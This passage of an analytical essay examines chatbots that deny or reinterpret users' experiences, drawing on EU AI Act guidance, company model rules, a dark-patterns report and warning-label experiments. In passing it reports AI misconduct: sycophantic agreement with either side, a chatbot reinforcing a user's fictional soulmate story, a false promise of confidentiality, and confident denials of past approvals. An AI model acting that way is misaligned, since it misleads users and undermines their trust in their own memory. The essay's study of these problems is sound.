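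The calm user's case is harder to classify. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* discusses a similar one, in which a mental health assistant influences its patients by appealing to social stereotypes. This influence falls between persuasion and coercion, a large grey area where not all influence is manipulative. Telling a calm user to "take a breath" probably belongs there too. The developer could defend the habit on the grounds that comfort sometimes saves a life. That is a good reason to offer comfort widely, but it gives this user no reason to believe that she is distressed.

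Klenk's theory also implies that two chatbots could send the man the same correct reply about the traffic lights, yet only one would be treating him properly. That one bases its reply on how traffic lights work. The other disputes anything unusual, so it would also tell a woman with a real stalker that she was imagining him. The man couldn't tell them apart from a single reply. Ordinary GPT-4o came close to the second kind in the conspiracy experiments, since it argued for whichever side the researchers chose.

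A false denial can also wrong someone without manipulating them. A bank clerk who tells a customer that she must have imagined depositing her wages, without checking her account, is negligent even if he gains nothing from her confusion. In the chatbot's case, the negligence would lie with whoever let it answer questions about approvals without access to the records.

### Authority over one's own experience

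The customer can complain partly because she was there when she paid in the money. Many people feel that something similar applies to all of a person's experience, and that others need a special reason to contradict it. As an argument about chatbots, this runs as follows:

1. A person usually has evidence about her own experience that others lack, because she had the feeling or was in the room.
2. Anyone without that evidence should not tell her that her account is false unless they have a specific reason to think so.
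3. A chatbot usually has no evidence about her experience except what she has typed.
4. A chatbot should therefore usually not tell her that her account is false.
5. If it does so anyway, it treats her as an unreliable witness to her own life and may damage her self-trust.
6. The people responsible for the chatbot have then wronged her.

The argument forbids groundless contradiction but doesn't require agreement. A chatbot that answers "I can't tell whether that happened" has respected it fully.

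The obvious objection is that people misremember and deceive themselves. In the robbery experiment, even people nobody had misled got some details wrong. And a man may insist that he isn't angry with his brother while slamming doors, when his wife may know that he is.

This objection is weaker than it first appears. The wife has a specific reason to disagree, because she has heard the doors. The argument already allows exceptions for specific evidence like hers, which general facts about human fallibility don't provide.

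The objection does challenge the third premise, because chatbots increasingly have other evidence. A chatbot that keeps months of conversations might have a message in which the man wrote that he would never forgive his brother. It could quote the message and ask what he makes of it. He would then have evidence to assess, rather than only the chatbot's claim that he is angry.

A more serious difficulty is that people's accounts mix experience with explanation. The man at the traffic lights has good evidence that the lights changed as he approached and the best possible evidence that he felt singled out, but he has no special authority over why they changed. Allan Brooks likewise knew that his theory excited him, but his excitement was not evidence that the mathematics worked.

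Experience and explanation are often hard to separate. "My sister mocked me" describes both what the user heard and what her sister meant. The woman in the Skeptical Peers case was explaining her experience when she attributed it to her gender, but she had lived through all the incidents and her fellow students had not. That authority did not make her explanation certain, but it gave them a reason to take it seriously.

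*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* holds that people have a right to decide what their own emotions mean. If so, a chatbot that tells a user "you are distressed" oversteps even when its guess is accurate. The same reasoning doesn't apply to events, since nobody has a right to decide what happened at a meeting.

### The designer's dilemma

A developer cannot consider each conversation separately, so it has to train general habits into the model. If the model accepts every account, it will tell some deluded people that they are right. If it readily disputes unusual accounts, it will make some people doubt things that really happened to them.

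Suppose 1,000 users report something strange, such as a neighbour following them, and 980 are right while 20 are deluded. A chatbot that disputes every report wrongly contradicts 980 people, and one that accepts every report supports 20 delusions. Disputing them all is better only if:

harm of supporting one delusion > 49 × harm of one wrongful contradiction

These numbers are invented, but accurate ones wouldn't settle the matter. A delusion can end in someone's death, and so can persuading a woman that her stalker doesn't exist. The developer would do better to find a reply that does little harm to either group.

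One such reply is to admit what the model can't know. The human resources chatbot could write, "I can't see our earlier conversations, so I can't tell whether I approved it." This is true whether or not the employee remembers correctly. But the gap in the model's knowledge has to be real. "I can't know whether traffic lights send you messages" would be false modesty, because how traffic lights work is well known.

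The chatbot can also suggest a way to check. The employee can look at the company's log, and the man can stand at the junction for ten minutes to see whether the lights change the same way for other people. But checks don't help everyone. A person can explain away the result, as the chatbot did for Micky Small when she found no bench at Carpinteria. For someone like Tanesini's traveller, who cannot stop looking for her passport, another check would make the problem worse.

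Asking about a feeling is usually better than interpreting it. "Are you curious about this, or is it getting you down?" would have taken the calm user a few seconds to answer. But a question can contain a claim, as the misleading question about the robbers' car did. "How long have you felt unlovable?" is still a reinterpretation. Frequent questions are also tiresome. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists asking more than necessary during simple tasks among the faults Claude should avoid.

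Anthropic also describes a case in which kindness and accuracy conflict. Someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done, but Claude could point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. Both points can be true, but choosing them for comfort is a mild form of selective emphasis, which the constitution forbids when it creates a false impression. The reply stays honest only if the person can ask again and get a straight answer.

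For the man at the traffic lights, these approaches work best together. The chatbot can accept that the lights changed when he arrived, ask how he has been feeling, explain what controls the lights, and suggest that he talk to a doctor or someone he trusts. This disputes his explanation without denying what he saw. It may not change his mind, since a person can hold a delusion despite any amount of evidence, but it doesn't support the delusion. The same approach would do little harm to a woman with a real stalker if the chatbot explained how to document the incidents and get help, and didn't offer an innocent explanation for them.

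### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, set out four conditions that must all be met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
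3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if the system learned them without anyone intending it. A model might pick them up from its training data, or because people rated them highly during training. The third condition covers an effect as well as an objective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban can apply without intention to manipulate, and notes that the Commission's original proposal covered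 only subliminal techniques.

The ban is therefore closer to Klenk's theory than to accounts of gaslighting that require an aim. But the Commission makes an exception that is important for unintended denials. A system that only incidentally produces false information may not count as using deceptive techniques. A provider has the best claim to this exception if it has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and the system is neither meant for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

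The false denial of the employee's holiday probably falls outside the ban in Article 5(1)(a). It looks like an incidental error, and the likely harm is a lost airfare and an unpleasant week. If she only becomes less sure of her memory and does nothing about it, the third condition also fails, because the ban requires a distorted decision and a loss of self-trust alone is not enough.

A similar error about medicine could come much closer to breaking the rules. Suppose a health chatbot tells a man that he hasn't taken his heart tablets this morning. He remembers taking them, but he defers to the chatbot and takes a second dose that puts him in hospital. He has made a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, the harm is serious, and health is one of the areas where the exception for incidental errors is weakest. Regulators would still have to decide whether one error amounts to a technique.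 The case would be stronger if the chatbot made such denials repeatedly and the company could have foreseen them but did nothing to prevent them.

In a comparable example from the Commission, a chatbot meant to support healthy habits exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, which could reasonably be expected to cause a heart attack. The Commission considers this prohibited if the provider took no suitable precautions, even though nobody intended the harm.

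Telling a calm user to take a breath would almost never meet the conditions, since it rarely changes a decision or causes significant harm. Disputing the man's belief about traffic lights should count as lawful persuasion. Under the Commission's test, persuasion is lawful if the system is open about what it is doing, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves the person free to evaluate that information.

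An employer who instructed the chatbot to deny approvals would meet the condition about techniques far more easily, but the ban would still not apply unless the harm were significant. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly and be hard to measure, so months of deliberate denials might qualify, though a single denial would not.

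Such harm is hard to prove with the evidence available. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional or relational harm across the population, though a growing number of studies report correlations. This is less of an obstacle in an individual case, because under the Act, significant harm need only be reasonably likely, and regulators can examine what happened to one person.

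Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Consumer, employment and data protection law also apply. Employment law is probably the most useful of these rules for an employee who has lost her holiday.

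### What companies ask of their models

AI companies publish their own rules, which cover many situations that the European ban does not. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. One of its principles is "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI explained in its summary of an earlier version as helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda.

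That principle doesn't clearly cover an unintended denial, because a mistake need not serve an agenda, and other rules fit better. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the earlier version, which include "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and one about expressing uncertainty. If lying means asserting something one knows to be false, the human resources chatbot did not lie when it denied approving the holiday, but it failed to express uncertainty about a conversation it couldn't see. Under another heading, models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, which would suit the calm user.

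The rules about uncertainty and clarifying questions are among the weaker ones, because OpenAI classes them as guidelines, which are defaults that users and developers can override. The rules set out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, call the Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems, and they introduce tests that measure how well models follow it.

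Anthropic's constitution for Claude defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, and deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that the person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to. Both definitions require an attempt, so a sincere error is neither. Anthropic also wants Claude to be "calibrated", which means not conveying more confidence than it has. Claude would break that rule, intentionally or not, if it firmly denied that a conversation it cannot see took place.

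Anthropic's practical test for manipulation treats influence as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or the person would be upset to discover it. This is close to the theory that manipulation is hidden influence, and both would miss a false denial that a model produces by mistake, because there is nothing to disclose.

The constitution does address the employer who wants a chatbot to deny approvals. Businesses that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls "operators", may rename it, restrict the subjects it discusses and have it keep some information private. They may not make it give users false information that could deceive them, or turn it against users' basic interests. The chatbot could therefore say "I can't discuss past approvals", but not "I never approved that".

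Two of Anthropic's requirements for Claude apply to the man at the traffic lights. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", even when honesty is unwelcome, and engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation. It should also respect people's right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. Claude could meet both requirements by explaining how the lights work and leaving him to think about it.

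Replacement stories raise a different problem, because the honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. If a user asks Claude to play a character, the character's false statements are not lies, because the user knows they are part of a performance. Micky Small says she never requested role play. A user in that position has not agreed to a performance, so when she asks whether the soulmate is real, the rules call for a plain answer. But if a user did set up a game, the same question could be part of it, and the model would have to judge whether she had stopped playing.

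The companies can choose how far to follow these rules. Outside groups have also proposed standards. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 "dark patterns", meaning deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. They judge these from the user's point of view, whether or not anyone intended them.

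An unintended denial qualifies under this approach because hallucinations, which are invented and unsupported statements, are one of the 37 patterns. So are sycophancy and selective framing, in which a chatbot emphasises some information and plays down the rest. A drawback of this breadth is that the label covers both a careless mistake about a holiday and a deliberate trick to sell something. The report reviews earlier research on dark patterns and gives examples. It identifies ways chatbots could mislead people but does not measure how often they do.

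Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between products show how much design matters, even when a particular reply comes from the model. When they told Meta's chatbot a secret in one test, it promised not to tell a soul, although company staff may be able to read such conversations. Like the human resources chatbot, it made a confident statement about records it had no basis for describing, though it didn't dispute anything the user remembered.

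Their recommendations cover privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and financial harm. They would require users to opt in to role play and simulated emotion. That might have made Micky Small less uncertain about whether she was in a story, but it would not help an employee facing a false denial.

### Whether warnings protect people

Many chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. Such notices could help a provider argue that it has informed users of the system's limits, as the Commission expects. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether these notices also protect the reader.

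In two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total, some participants read a misleading article written with ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Others read a harmless article. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory, to measure how far the misleading article had influenced their reasoning. They also rated their trust in AI-generated information.

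The researchers tried three safeguards. One was ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", placed after the article. Another was a longer warning before the article, which explained that AI can repeat human biases and invent evidence. The third was a debunking afterwards, which told readers that much of the article's evidence was incorrect and summarised criticisms of the theory.

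| Safeguard | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the misleading article |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's notice | No clear change | No clear change |
| Advance warning | Lower | No clear change |
| Debunking | No clear change | Lower |
| Advance warning and debunking | Lower | No longer detectable |

The notice had no measurable effect. The advance warning made people more suspicious of AI in general, but they still relied on the article they had just read. Only the notice and warning together brought their answers close to those of people who had never seen the article. Even then, the data favoured "no remaining influence" over "some influence" by only about two to one, so a small effect may have remained.

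The difference between the warning and the debunking is also less clear than the table suggests. Debunking reduced the article's influence and the warning did not reliably do so, but Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two groups directly. Both effects were fairly small. Attributing the article to a human author instead of ChatGPT made no clear difference to its influence, so readers did not seem to discount it when told a machine wrote it.

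Spearing and colleagues suggest that the advance warning may have failed because participants didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. If so, a warning might work better when a chatbot denies something the user remembers, because the user can compare the denial with her own memory. The employee remembers reading the approval, and a reminder that chatbots can be wrong about past conversations might prompt her to check the log. The reminder would help less if her memory had faded. The experiments didn't test either situation, because participants read an article without having a conversation and weren't defending anything they had experienced.

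General warnings about AI, like the warnings given to eyewitnesses, can make people distrust accurate information. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated even true headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. The man at the traffic lights might also dismiss a correct explanation because he had read a notice that chatbots make mistakes. In the holiday case, the company could avoid this problem by having its system check any denial against the log before sending it.
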